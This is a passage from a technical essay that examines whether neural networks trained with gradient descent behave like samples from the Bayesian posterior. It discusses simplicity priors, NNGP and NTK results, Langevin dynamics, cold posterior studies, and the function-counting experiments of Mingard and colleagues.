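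Those floors assume the best possible ranking, which real networks may not have. A Zipf prior that ranked the functions in random order would be useless, because the training labels would carry no information about the other labels. The thesis gives a similar example, a kernel whose prior follows Zipf's law but retains no information about the structure of the inputs. It also finds that different architectures rank functions differently, so one may generalise better than another.

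### The bias depends on the parts of the network

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by changing one component at a time. They gave networks random weights, computed the output on a regular grid of inputs, and measured its complexity by the frequencies of the sine waves needed to build it, the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures correlated closely.

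Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with more layers or larger weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks. The width of the layers had no effect on complexity.

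Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. Its parameters directly set the strengths and phases of a fixed set of sine waves, so with random parameters its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but Teney and colleagues call the result "practically useless" because it lacks a complexity bias. This is a counterexample to the idea that gradient descent is enough for generalisation, although it doesn't show how much gradient descent contributes in ordinary networks.

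### The ordered and chaotic regimes

Because tanh networks are sensitive to weight size, researchers can vary σ_w, the standard deviation of the initial weights, to change the prior while keeping the architecture and data fixed. When σ_w is small, the signals from two different inputs become more alike with each layer, and the network is in the ordered regime. When it is large, the signals become less alike, and the network is in the chaotic regime. In an infinitely wide network, the outputs for different inputs become independent as both depth and σ_w go to infinity. Each label is then equally likely to take either value, and the prior over labellings of m inputs is exactly uniform, P(f) = 2^(−m), as Mingard and colleagues show in an appendix to the 2023 preprint. This doesn't happen in ReLU networks, because scaling up their weights mostly scales up their outputs.

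In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of that study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far of whether the prior predicts what training finds. They used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units on the seven-input Boolean problem and estimated the priors from 10^8 random draws. At σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of ReLU networks, and P(K) was nearly flat. At σ_w = 8, P(K) rose exponentially with K, although they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. The average probability is only 3 × 10^−39, so even the simplest functions would turn up about once in 30 trillion draws.

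They then trained both kinds of network with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopping at the first perfect fit, and tested them on the other 64. They used 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 had much higher test errors and typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the most common result at σ_w = 1 was simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. This is partly unavoidable, because every learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong when averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, so one that does better than that on simple targets must do worse on others.

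The difference was larger in another experiment, with 100 training examples. Among 10,000 samples, every function from the networks with σ_w = 8 had a higher K than any from the networks with σ_w = 1, with the divide at about 70. SGD did not compensate for the weaker prior at σ_w = 8.

### Predicting trained networks from the prior

The main test was quantitative. If a function f gets a fraction ε(f) of all inputs wrong, the chance that it fits m random training examples is about (1 − ε(f))^m. Averaging Bayes' rule over training sets then gives

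average P(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / average P(S)

Nobody can evaluate this for 10^38 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity K. For each K, they averaged the likelihood (1 − ε)^m over the five functions with the lowest error ε, multiplied by P(K), and rescaled the results to sum to 1. To find the best functions, they checked every function that differs from the target on up to five inputs (about 276 million) and sampled others further away. The prediction uses no information about SGD, because the likelihood depends only on the target and the amount of data, and P(K) depends only on the untrained network.

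They compared the predictions with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks reached, for targets with K of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples, and both values of σ_w. In all 18 comparisons, the predictions captured the main trends, including the shift towards complex functions at σ_w = 8 and the concentration around the target's complexity as the data increased. Using one function or fifty instead of five changed little.

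That is impressive for such a rough method. It gives every function of a given complexity the likelihood of the best five at that complexity, though most functions of high complexity have errors near 50%. Mingard and colleagues assume, without proof, that the result scales like the true posterior. The likelihood formula also treats training examples as independent draws, but no input appears twice in the experiment. For a function with five wrong labels out of 128, the formula gives a 28% chance of fitting 32 examples, while the exact value is 23%. With 100 examples, it gives 1.9% while the exact value is 0.04%, so the prediction at that size gives far too much weight to functions with only a few wrong labels.

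The comparison is also between distributions over complexity, which, like a comparison of test errors, is a weaker test than one function by function.

σ_w sets both the prior and the starting points of SGD. If SGD stays close to where it starts, that alone will make its solutions resemble random networks with the same σ_w, and we can't tell from the experiment whether volume across the whole fitting set matters. In the thesis, Mingard similarly takes the agreement as a sign that the optimiser mainly samples solutions near the initial weight scale. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, could move a network from the chaotic regime back towards the ordered one, and the prior at its original σ_w would then describe it less well.

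The study covers images less completely, because the likelihood cannot be computed for problems this large and there is therefore no prediction to compare with the trained networks. On the digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10, larger σ_w and more layers raised the test error of tanh networks, and larger σ_w also made random networks more complex. The advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank when a quarter and then half of the MNIST training labels were corrupted, as the Boolean results would suggest.

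### Weight decay as a known bias term

The thesis also has a model in which the effect of weight decay can be written down. Its first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit checks a condition such as "input 1 is on and input 3 is off". A random sign determines whether the network outputs 1 when any condition holds or only when none does. A function's complexity is the number of input mentions in the shortest formula of this kind, which equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights that can compute the function. In 10^8 random draws with four inputs, simple functions were far more common than complex ones, and only 631 of the 65,536 possible functions never appeared.

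Mingard trained networks of this type on seven inputs with a random-walk sampler that targets the posterior without using gradients. Adding weight decay of strength λ changes the target to approximately

P_λ(f|S) ∝ e^(−λK(f)) × P(f|S)

The approximation assumes that the networks with the fewest non-zero weights contribute most of the total for each function. The exponential factor plays the role of p_bias at the level of functions, and here its form is known before anyone measures a test error.

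Weight decay clearly helped on simple targets. For the parity of four of the seven inputs, whose shortest formula has 32 mentions of inputs, the sampler reached 89% test accuracy without weight decay and 100% with it. With the prior alone, the sampler found a fairly good function but not the exact one. Weight decay did not help with parities of more than four inputs. For the parity of all seven, which needs 448 mentions, more training data lowered the test accuracy.

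## Is there any model in which training provably samples the posterior?

Yes. If a model is linear in its parameters and its starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian, gradient descent on squared error ends at an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, so training adds no further bias. Neural networks meet these conditions only in special cases.

### Two weights and one equation

Suppose we keep the regression model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the single training input (1, 1), but change the target to 1. The fitting set is then the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. We draw both starting weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and train on the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

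As before, gradient descent moves both weights equally, so their sum goes to 1 while their difference d = w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. The run therefore ends at

w₁ = (1 + d)/2, w₂ = (1 − d)/2

which is the point on the line closest to the start. Since d starts with mean 0 and variance 2, the final w₁ is Gaussian with mean 1/2 and variance 1/2.

Now suppose that instead of training, we draw the weights from the same Gaussian and keep only the draws whose sum is within a tiny distance of 1. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are independent, so selecting on the sum does not affect d. Among the draws we keep, d still has mean 0 and variance 2, and w₁ again has mean 1/2 and variance 1/2. The trained distribution and the posterior are therefore identical, and p_bias relative to the posterior is 1 everywhere on the line.

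The argument works for any number of weights. Let each row of a matrix Φ hold the features of one training input, let y be the list of targets, and suppose there are more weights than examples. Gradient descent then ends at

θ_f = θ_i + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(y − Φθ_i)

This is the starting point projected onto the set of exact fits. Every gradient is a combination of the rows of Φ, so training can't change the part of θ that is perpendicular to all of them. With independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, that part is also independent of the outputs on the training inputs, so conditioning on those outputs does not change its distribution. SGD gives the same endpoint if it converges, because the gradient of a batch is a combination of the same rows. The features can be any fixed functions of the input, as long as the weights enter linearly. (Deep linear networks multiply layers of weights together,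 so the result does not cover them.)

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to a 2017 workshop paper by Matthews and colleagues, who called the procedure "sample-then-optimize".

The exact match depends on both weights starting from Gaussians with equal variances. Suppose w₁ starts with variance 4 and w₂ with variance 1. Conditioning on w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives w₁ a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.8, since the weight with the larger variance probably accounts for more of the sum. Gradient descent still moves both weights equally, so w₁ ends with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25. Making the steps for w₁ four times as large as those for w₂ restores the exact match.

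Training also fails to sample the posterior if both weights start uniformly between −1 and 1, because a quarter of the runs end outside that square, where the posterior probability is zero. The exact result therefore applies to a Gaussian prior and doesn't extend to a uniform prior, which measures volume in a box.

It also assumes that the targets contain no noise. If the target is the true value plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the posterior for w₁ has mean 1/3 and variance 2/3, but gradient descent run to convergence still gives a mean and variance of 1/2. To sample the correct posterior, we can add fresh noise to the target in each run and penalise the squared distance from the starting weights. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses such a loss and traces the method to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010.

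### Infinitely wide networks

A very wide neural network behaves almost as if it were linear in its parameters. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved this for squared error and a sufficiently small learning rate. With hidden layers of width n, the outputs stay within order 1/√n of those of a linear model built from the network's gradients at initialization. Each weight moves very little, but there are so many that their combined changes can still fit the data.

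Two kernels describe the result. The NNGP kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between a random network's outputs at inputs x and x′. The NTK Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters at x and x′. It determines how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. X stands for all the training inputs, and K_XX is the matrix of K's values for every pair of them.

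If only the last layer trains, the network is a linear model whose features are the activations of the last hidden layer. The tangent kernel of that layer alone is K, and the sample-then-optimize result applies. Over random starts, the trained outputs are Gaussian with

mean at x = K_xX K_XX⁻¹ y

covariance of x and x′ = K_xx′ − K_xX K_XX⁻¹ K_Xx′

This is exactly the NNGP posterior for noiseless targets.

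When every layer trains, a run that starts at the random function f₀ ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The starting function still has covariance K, but the correction uses Θ. The outputs are Gaussian with

mean at x = Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ y

covariance of x and x′ = K_xx′ + Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ K_XX Θ_XX⁻¹ Θ_Xx′ − Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ K_Xx′ − K_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ Θ_Xx′

Lee and colleagues point out that this distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when the two kernels are proportional, as they are for networks with an identity activation function and no bias terms. As in the two-weight model with unequal variances, this happens because the random start has one covariance and the training steps follow another.

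An invented example shows how large such a difference can be. Take one training input with target 1 and one test input. Let K be 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between them, and let the corresponding values of Θ be 2 and 0.6. Training only the last layer gives the test output a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it is positive in 72% of runs. Training every layer gives a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.79, so it is positive in 63%. Infinite width alone therefore does not make P_OPT equal to P_B, and the difference can affect the predicted labels.

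Lee and colleagues tested the formulas on 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units, trained on 128 examples. They tracked the networks' outputs for inputs on a line between two training inputs. The mean and spread of these outputs matched the formulas for training all layers throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar to the distribution of outputs at the end of training, but visibly different.

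He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a way to restore a posterior while training every layer. The layers before the last contribute Θ − K to the training kernel but add no matching variance to the starting function. He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function δ to the network's output. To construct it, they draw a second set of initial parameters, set its last layer to zero, and take the dot product with the slopes of the output at the actual start:

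δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ_i) · θ*

where θ* is the second set of parameters. The sum f₀ + δ has covariance Θ, so the start now matches the training steps. At infinite width each run ends at an exact posterior draw, with the same mean as ordinary full training and covariance

Θ_xx′ − Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ Θ_Xx′

In the invented example, the mean is still 0.3 but the variance rises from 0.79 to 1.82. He et al. prove that their method always makes more cautious predictions than ordinary training in this limit. However, the prior here has kernel Θ, whereas randomly initialised networks have kernel K. The method gives a modified network a Bayesian interpretation, but this does not imply that ordinary training samples the posterior over ordinary random networks.

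These formulas also condition on the output for each training input equaling its target exactly, whereas the 0-or-1 likelihood of Mingard and colleagues requires only the right sign. In the example, the NNGP posterior probability that the test input gets a positive label is 72% if the training output must be exactly 1, but 67% if it only has to be positive.

A more serious limit is that hidden activations barely change during training at infinite width, so the network does not learn new features. Lee and colleagues also found that the linear approximation gets worse at a fixed width as the training set grows.

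### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of gradient descent mentioned earlier, is another exact route to the posterior, and it works at any width. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describe it in an appendix. Let C(θ) be the training loss, summed over the examples and measured as minus the log probability of the correct label, plus a penalty (λ/2)|θ|² on large weights. The penalty is the contribution of a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, so the posterior is proportional to e^(−C(θ)). The parameters then follow

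dθ/dt = −∇C(θ) + noise

The noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, with variance 2T per unit of time, where T is called the temperature. To find where the process settles, consider a large population of networks with density p(θ). The slope carries them downhill at a rate p∇C, and the noise spreads them from crowded regions into emptier ones at a rate T∇p. The density stops changing when these flows cancel, that is, when p∇C + T∇p = 0. The solution is

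p(θ) ∝ e^(−C(θ)/T)

At T = 1 this distribution is the posterior. The calculation uses no assumption about width or linearity, and the starting point has no influence on the final distribution. In the linear model, by contrast, all the randomness came from the starting point.

The chance of finding the network in a given basin is therefore proportional to the integral of e^(−C) over that basin, so it depends on the basin's width as well as its depth. If two basins are equally deep and roughly quadratic, the ratio of their chances is the ratio of their volumes. For this training method, the claim that training favors large basins is a theorem, provided that training runs long enough.

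### Where SGD departs from Langevin dynamics

SGD is noisy too, because it estimates the gradient from batches. Smith and Le define its noise scale as g ≈ ηN/B, where η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. SGD would approximate Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to g if this noise were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in parameter space, but real batch noise varies with both direction and position.

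Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated what uneven noise does near a single minimum. They assume a quadratic loss with curvature matrix A, small steps, and Gaussian noise with a constant covariance matrix G. With a constant learning rate, SGD settles into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) G

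whereas the posterior covariance is A⁻¹/N. If A and G are both diagonal, we can solve the equation one direction at a time. The variance under SGD is then the posterior variance multiplied by ηN G_j/(2B), where G_j is the noise variance in direction j. The curvature cancels, but the noise does not, so no single learning rate can be right for two directions with different noise. With noise variances of 1 and 9, the best compromise by the criterion of Mandt and colleagues gives one direction a fifth of its posterior variance and the other 1.8 times its own.

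Replacing the learning rate with the matrix (2B/N) G⁻¹ makes the match to the posterior exact under the paper's assumptions. This is impractical for large networks, because the number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of parameters. The result also describes only how SGD moves within one basin, and differences in test error may depend more on which basin it enters.

SGD's noise can disappear in an overparameterised model. If a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the loss gradient is zero on each example and therefore on every batch. In the two-weight model, SGD stops at the first point it reaches on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, whereas Langevin dynamics would keep moving along the line.

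Only weight decay keeps that movement within bounds. With λ = 0, the difference w₁ − w₂ would wander ever further from its start and never settle into a distribution, because the prior enters Langevin dynamics only through the penalty. In SGD without weight decay, the prior can come only from the starting weights. That is enough for linear regression, as the exact result shows, but not for linear classification with the logistic loss, where the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin from any start.

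The temperature is a problem too. The posterior does not depend on learning rate or batch size, so if changing them changes the test error of trained networks, SGD cannot match the posterior at every setting. Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 MNIST digits, without weight decay. Test accuracy was best at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as expected if the effect depends on the noise scale g. In another experiment, weight decay greatly reduced the difference in accuracy between batches of 30 and full-batch training. I read this as evidence that SGD noise affects generalisation, but not that SGD samples the posterior at some best setting.

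Finally, the Langevin guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite time. Mandt and colleagues note that the time needed to escape a basin typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, so a run of ordinary length may never move between basins. Duvenaud, Maclaurin and Adams, in *Early Stopping as Nonparametric Variational Inference*, treat the result of stopping SGD before convergence as a sample from the distribution that the optimisation steps produce from the initial one. This distribution exists after any number of steps, but it only approximates the posterior, and the quality of the approximation depends on when training stops.

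### Sampling the posterior of finite networks

Since no theorem covers SGD on ordinary networks, researchers have tried to sample the networks' posteriors and compare the predictions with those of SGD. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used Langevin dynamics with momentum and minibatch gradients to sample posteriors for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs and a text network on IMDB film reviews. For each input, they averaged the predictions of many sampled networks.

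At T = 1, the true posterior, these averages predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, the results improved below T = 1/10, and at T = 1/10,000 the average beat SGD. Wenzel and colleagues call this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. Lowering the temperature to T means counting every training example 1/T times and sharpening the prior accordingly, which Bayesian theory does not justify.

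If the effect is real, SGD finds better functions than sampling from the posterior does, and a bias term is needed to explain the difference. But this posterior differs slightly from the one defined by the fitting set. Its likelihood penalises wrong training labels without ruling them out, so at T = 1 it can include networks that make training errors. Cooling favours networks with lower loss, so some of the improvement could come from a better fit to the training data.

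The sampler may also have been at fault. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, objected that Wenzel and colleagues left out the Metropolis adjustment, a step that accepts or rejects each move to correct errors from finite step sizes. Wenzel and colleagues had checked their sampler in several ways. For example, on synthetic data whose labels came from the prior, it agreed closely with a more exact method and did best at T = 1.

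In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied that more exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), to networks of similar size. HMC simulates a particle sliding over the loss surface, computes every gradient from the full training set, and includes the accept-or-reject step. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so the team spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

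They reached the opposite conclusion. At T = 1, the average over HMC samples predicted better than standard training and better than a deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained from different random starts. They found little sign of a cold posterior effect and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. However, HMC did poorly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

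The comparison with deep ensembles is more informative here because it compares an average over posterior draws with an average over training runs. The ensemble's predictions differed from HMC's, but they were about as close to HMC's as a standard Langevin sampler's were. Ordinary training can thus approximate the posterior's predictions about as well as a method designed to sample it. But averages can agree even when the individual networks behave differently, so this result does not settle whether P_OPT equals P_B.

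HMC also may not have reached the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran several chains and compared the variance across all of them with the variance within each. The chains covered nearly the same range for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but not for some individual weights. The online post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* argues that the chains therefore spend too little time in large basins, which should hold the simple functions.

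HMC did not generalise worse than SGD on the ordinary test sets, contrary to the post's claim. The post's point about the weights is harder to judge. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so two chains can differ in their weights while sampling the same functions in the right proportions. But chains with matching predictions could all have missed the same large region.

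The post also predicts that no training method can do better than Bayesian updating. This is true on average when the prior and the likelihood describe the data correctly, but nobody knows whether a randomly initialised network's prior does so for photographs.

More recent work suggests that approximations can themselves produce cold posterior effects. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared several approximations that need less compute than exact sampling. It tested each on three image datasets, without data augmentation, using four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10^−7. The results depended heavily on the method but little on the prior. The effect was pronounced for methods that treat every weight as an independent Gaussian, and it varied for the others. A poor result at T = 1 may therefore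 come from the approximation rather than the posterior itself. The paper also cites Nabarro and colleagues (2022), who found that the effect persisted even when the model handled augmentation in a principled way, so augmentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

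## Do trained networks find each function as often as the posterior predicts?

On easy classification tasks, trained networks mostly find each function roughly as often as the posterior predicts. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by Mingard and colleagues, compared the two distributions function by function. Its main finding was that, for the functions that turn up most often, the probabilities under training and under the posterior usually differ by less than a factor of ten. However, the match is much worse when some of the training labels are wrong, and the posterior in the paper's main experiment differs slightly from the one random sampling would give.

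Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, distinguishes two hypotheses. The first is that the prior strongly favours simple functions and that this helps networks generalise. The second is that a trained network's preferences come mainly from the prior, with only small corrections from the optimiser. Evidence that random networks compute simple functions supports the claim that the prior favours such functions, but training could still override this bias.

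In a small test in 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two variants of SGD gave Boolean functions of seven inputs similar probabilities to an approximate posterior, after training on 118 of the 128 possible inputs. They also had indirect evidence from a theorem about posterior draws. Suppose that m training examples come from a source that some function labels perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean true risk ε of networks drawn from the posterior then satisfies

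−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The error bound is low when a random network has a relatively high probability P(S) of fitting the training data. With 10,000 training images, the bound for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, was 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with SGD had errors of 2.3% and 32.0%, respectively. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the labels, both the bound and the measured error rose.

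The theorem covers only posterior draws, so its success with SGD is some evidence, though weak, that SGD behaves like posterior sampling. The MNIST bound is almost six times the measured error, so it would hold even if posterior draws made several times as many mistakes as trained networks, or far fewer.

### Counting functions in a million training runs

Mingard and colleagues ran their main experiment on the even-or-odd digit task, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They trained it a million times with SGD on squared error, with targets of +1 and −1 for the two classes. They stopped each run as soon as the network fit the training data, then counted how often each string of 100 test labels occurred.

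The 13.4% bound implies that P(S) was roughly 10^−620 for the convolutional network, so random draws would practically never fit the 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the NNGP to sample the posterior, with the same weight scale as the initialisation. They conditioned the NNGP on training outputs close to the targets, drew a million sets of test outputs, and read each label from the sign of the output.

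The two samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's, although about 10^30 functions fit the training data. The other 2.3% of SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws. For both methods, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. SGD's mean error was 1.88% and the posterior's was 1.61%, so SGD made about 17% more mistakes.

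Functions that generalize badly never turn up in a sample, so Mingard and colleagues constructed some by randomly flipping test labels, covering error rates from 0 to 100%, and approximated the posterior probability of each. The log probability fell almost linearly with the number of errors. These estimates are rough, since they imply a total probability of about 0.1 instead of 1. Mingard and colleagues have no such curve for SGD and only conjecture that it would have the same shape.

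The agreement on 913 functions is less surprising than it looks, because the 913 comparisons depend on about 100 numbers. Mingard and colleagues found that, under each method, errors on different test images are almost independent, so a function's probability is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. A few hard images matter far more than the rest. Independence and a low error rate also explain the large range of probabilities. For example, a classifier that independently gets each image wrong 2% of the time gets all 100 wrong with a probability of about 10^−170.

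When errors on different images are independent, logarithmic plots also make differences in error rate look small. Suppose one method misclassifies each image with probability 1% and another with probability 2%. The second makes twice as many mistakes on average, but the two methods' probabilities of finding any given function with up to three mistakes are within a factor of three of each other.

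So the digit experiment mainly shows that SGD and the posterior tend to misclassify the same few images, at about the same rates. Some images may be hard for any reasonable classifier. Changing the architecture gives somewhat stronger evidence that the posterior and training are linked. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, to a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. The probability of the best function they found rose under both the posterior and training.

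### Other networks and data

The table lists the comparisons in which Mingard and colleagues sampled both distributions, using squared error. The last two columns give the share of each distribution's probability that falls on functions that both methods found.

| Network and task | Training / test items | Error after training | Error of posterior draws | Shared part of training's probability | Shared part of posterior's probability |
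|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10,000 / 100 | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Convolutional, clothing | 10,000 / 100 | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 45,000 / 50 | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, radar | 301 / 50 | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Fully connected, digits with 20% random labels | 10,000 / 50 | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

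The clothing result is the closest match but also the least informative. Both methods produced one particular function more than 99% of the time, and the mean errors imply that it misclassifies two of the 100 images. The comparison therefore tests little beyond those two images.

The film-review task used an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. That comparison rests on only 2,200 training runs, so the small sample probably explains some of the missing overlap. In the radar task, which involves detecting structure in the ionosphere, almost everything the optimiser found was also in the posterior sample, but it missed functions that together account for more than half of the posterior's probability. More runs would have found some of these functions, but the optimiser's error was also lower than the posterior sample's, so it may have concentrated on a better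 part of the posterior.

Most of the other experiments used cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training is faster with this loss, and here Mingard and colleagues conditioned the posterior on correct labels alone. That posterior has no exact formula, so they approximated it with a Gaussian, using expectation propagation. The estimated probabilities still correlated strongly with those of trained networks but were too low overall, so Mingard and colleagues multiplied them by a constant. The constant was 3.59 for the digit network, 97 for the radar task and 115,000 for the LSTM. Because the LSTM correction is so large, the LSTM plot can show whether the two methods rank functions similarly, but not whether their probabilities agree.

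The match improved with more training data. With 1,000 digits and squared error, only about 40% of the optimiser's probability fell on functions that appeared in the posterior sample. The overlap was much greater with 5,000 and 10,000 digits. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a lower error concentrates both distributions on fewer functions, which makes two finite samples more likely to overlap.

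### What the optimiser changes

Mingard and colleagues also trained the digit network with four variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each parameter, using cross-entropy and batches of 128. The mean error was 2.63% for Adagrad, 2.20% for Adam, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSprop. For all four, how often training found each function correlated well with the posterior, even though Adagrad's mean error was 2.6 times RMSprop's.

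Batch size had a similar effect. Adam's error was 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalised better instead. The prior was the same in every case, so nobody could have predicted these differences from it.

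Training for another 64 epochs after the first fit lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and Adagrad's from 2.63% to 2.19%, but hardly changed RMSprop's. It also brought the probabilities closer to the posterior's. Stopping early may matter less here than in the two-weight classifier because training stops near the edge of the fitting set, and in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is near its edge. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.996% of the volume. To match the posterior, training would also have to reach every part of the edge in proportion to its volume, which does not follow from the geometry.

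These differences are small if the question is why overparameterised networks generalise at all, but large if it is how tuning can make them generalise better, a distinction Mingard and colleagues draw. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training data would get half the test images wrong, while the posterior and every optimiser they tried on the digits get between about 1% and 3% wrong. The choice of optimiser matters little compared with that drop from 50%, but the better of Adagrad and RMSprop still has less than half the error of the other.

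The NTK predicted SGD less well than the NNGP did, which is unexpected because the NTK describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks, while the NNGP involves no training. Functions found in ten million NTK samples covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability, against 97.70% for the NNGP. The NTK put much of its probability on a single function with two mistakes. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the NTK's infinitesimally small learning rate may be responsible. The result also makes it harder to explain the match between the NNGP and SGD by saying that wide networks train almost like linear models. If that were the reason, the NTK should have matched SGD closely too.

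### Why volume might predict where training ends

Their main explanation is the comparison of basins described earlier. A function with an enormous basin volume is probably close to many starting points, and many downhill paths will reach it. A function's basin volume need not equal its basin of attraction, the share of starting points from which training reaches it. But volumes differ so much between functions that even a rough relationship between the two sizes would produce a visible correlation.

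The argument depends on random starting points. If every run of plain gradient descent started with all weights at zero, every run would end at the same function, regardless of each function's volume in parameter space.

A second explanation is the "arrival of the frequent", which Schaper and Louis described in evolutionary biology in 2014. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on its sequence, and far more sequences fold into some shapes than into others. A population that mutates at random finds the common shapes first and may settle on one before a rarer, fitter shape appears. The chance that evolution finds a shape is roughly proportional to the share of sequences that produce it, and RNA found in nature fits this pattern.

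In the analogy, parameters correspond to sequences and functions to shapes. Unlike arguments from Langevin dynamics, this one does not require training to reach equilibrium, so it suits runs that stop as soon as they fit the training data. The analogy is imperfect because mutations are random, while a gradient has a specific direction and could in principle lead straight to a rare function. Mingard and colleagues call the parallel intriguing but say it needs further work.

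Both explanations require very unequal volumes. If the posterior were flatter, the optimiser's own preferences should show more clearly.

### Wrong labels weaken the match

Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels in the digit task. The posterior then favoured accurate functions less strongly, and the match deteriorated, as the last row of the table shows. The optimiser still found nearly all of the posterior's common functions. But three quarters of its runs ended at functions outside the posterior sample, and its mean error was 13.4% against the posterior's 5.80%. (The caption mentions both SGD and Adam, so it is unclear which of them produced the runs.)

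With clean labels, the optimiser had a lower error on the same 50 test images, 2.64% against 3.22%. The implicit bias term therefore helped slightly on clean data but did considerable harm on noisy data.

The volume argument predicts the weaker correlation, and Mingard and colleagues take it as support. However, the argument does not predict that the optimiser would do worse than the posterior. When the posterior is flatter, the optimiser's biases can affect which functions it finds, but the flatness doesn't determine whether those biases favour good functions or bad ones. So on data with many wrong labels, the prior alone is a poor guide to what this network learns, even though the architecture is the same and every run fits its training set.

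### Correct labels or outputs near a target?

The most serious problem is that the posterior in the main experiment conditions on outputs near the targets, whereas P_B requires only correct labels. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian likelihood with variance 0.002, or a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the output for each training image has to be very close to its target of +1 or −1. An output of 0.3 for an image with target +1 has the right sign, but this likelihood practically rules it out.

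With the same prior, the test error can differ by a factor of seven depending on whether the training output must equal its label or only have the same sign. Suppose there is one training input and one test input, both with the label +1, and a random network's outputs at the two inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If the training output must equal 1, the test output has mean 0.9 and variance 0.19, and its sign is wrong 2% of the time. If the training output only has to be positive, the sign of the test output is wrong 14% of the time.

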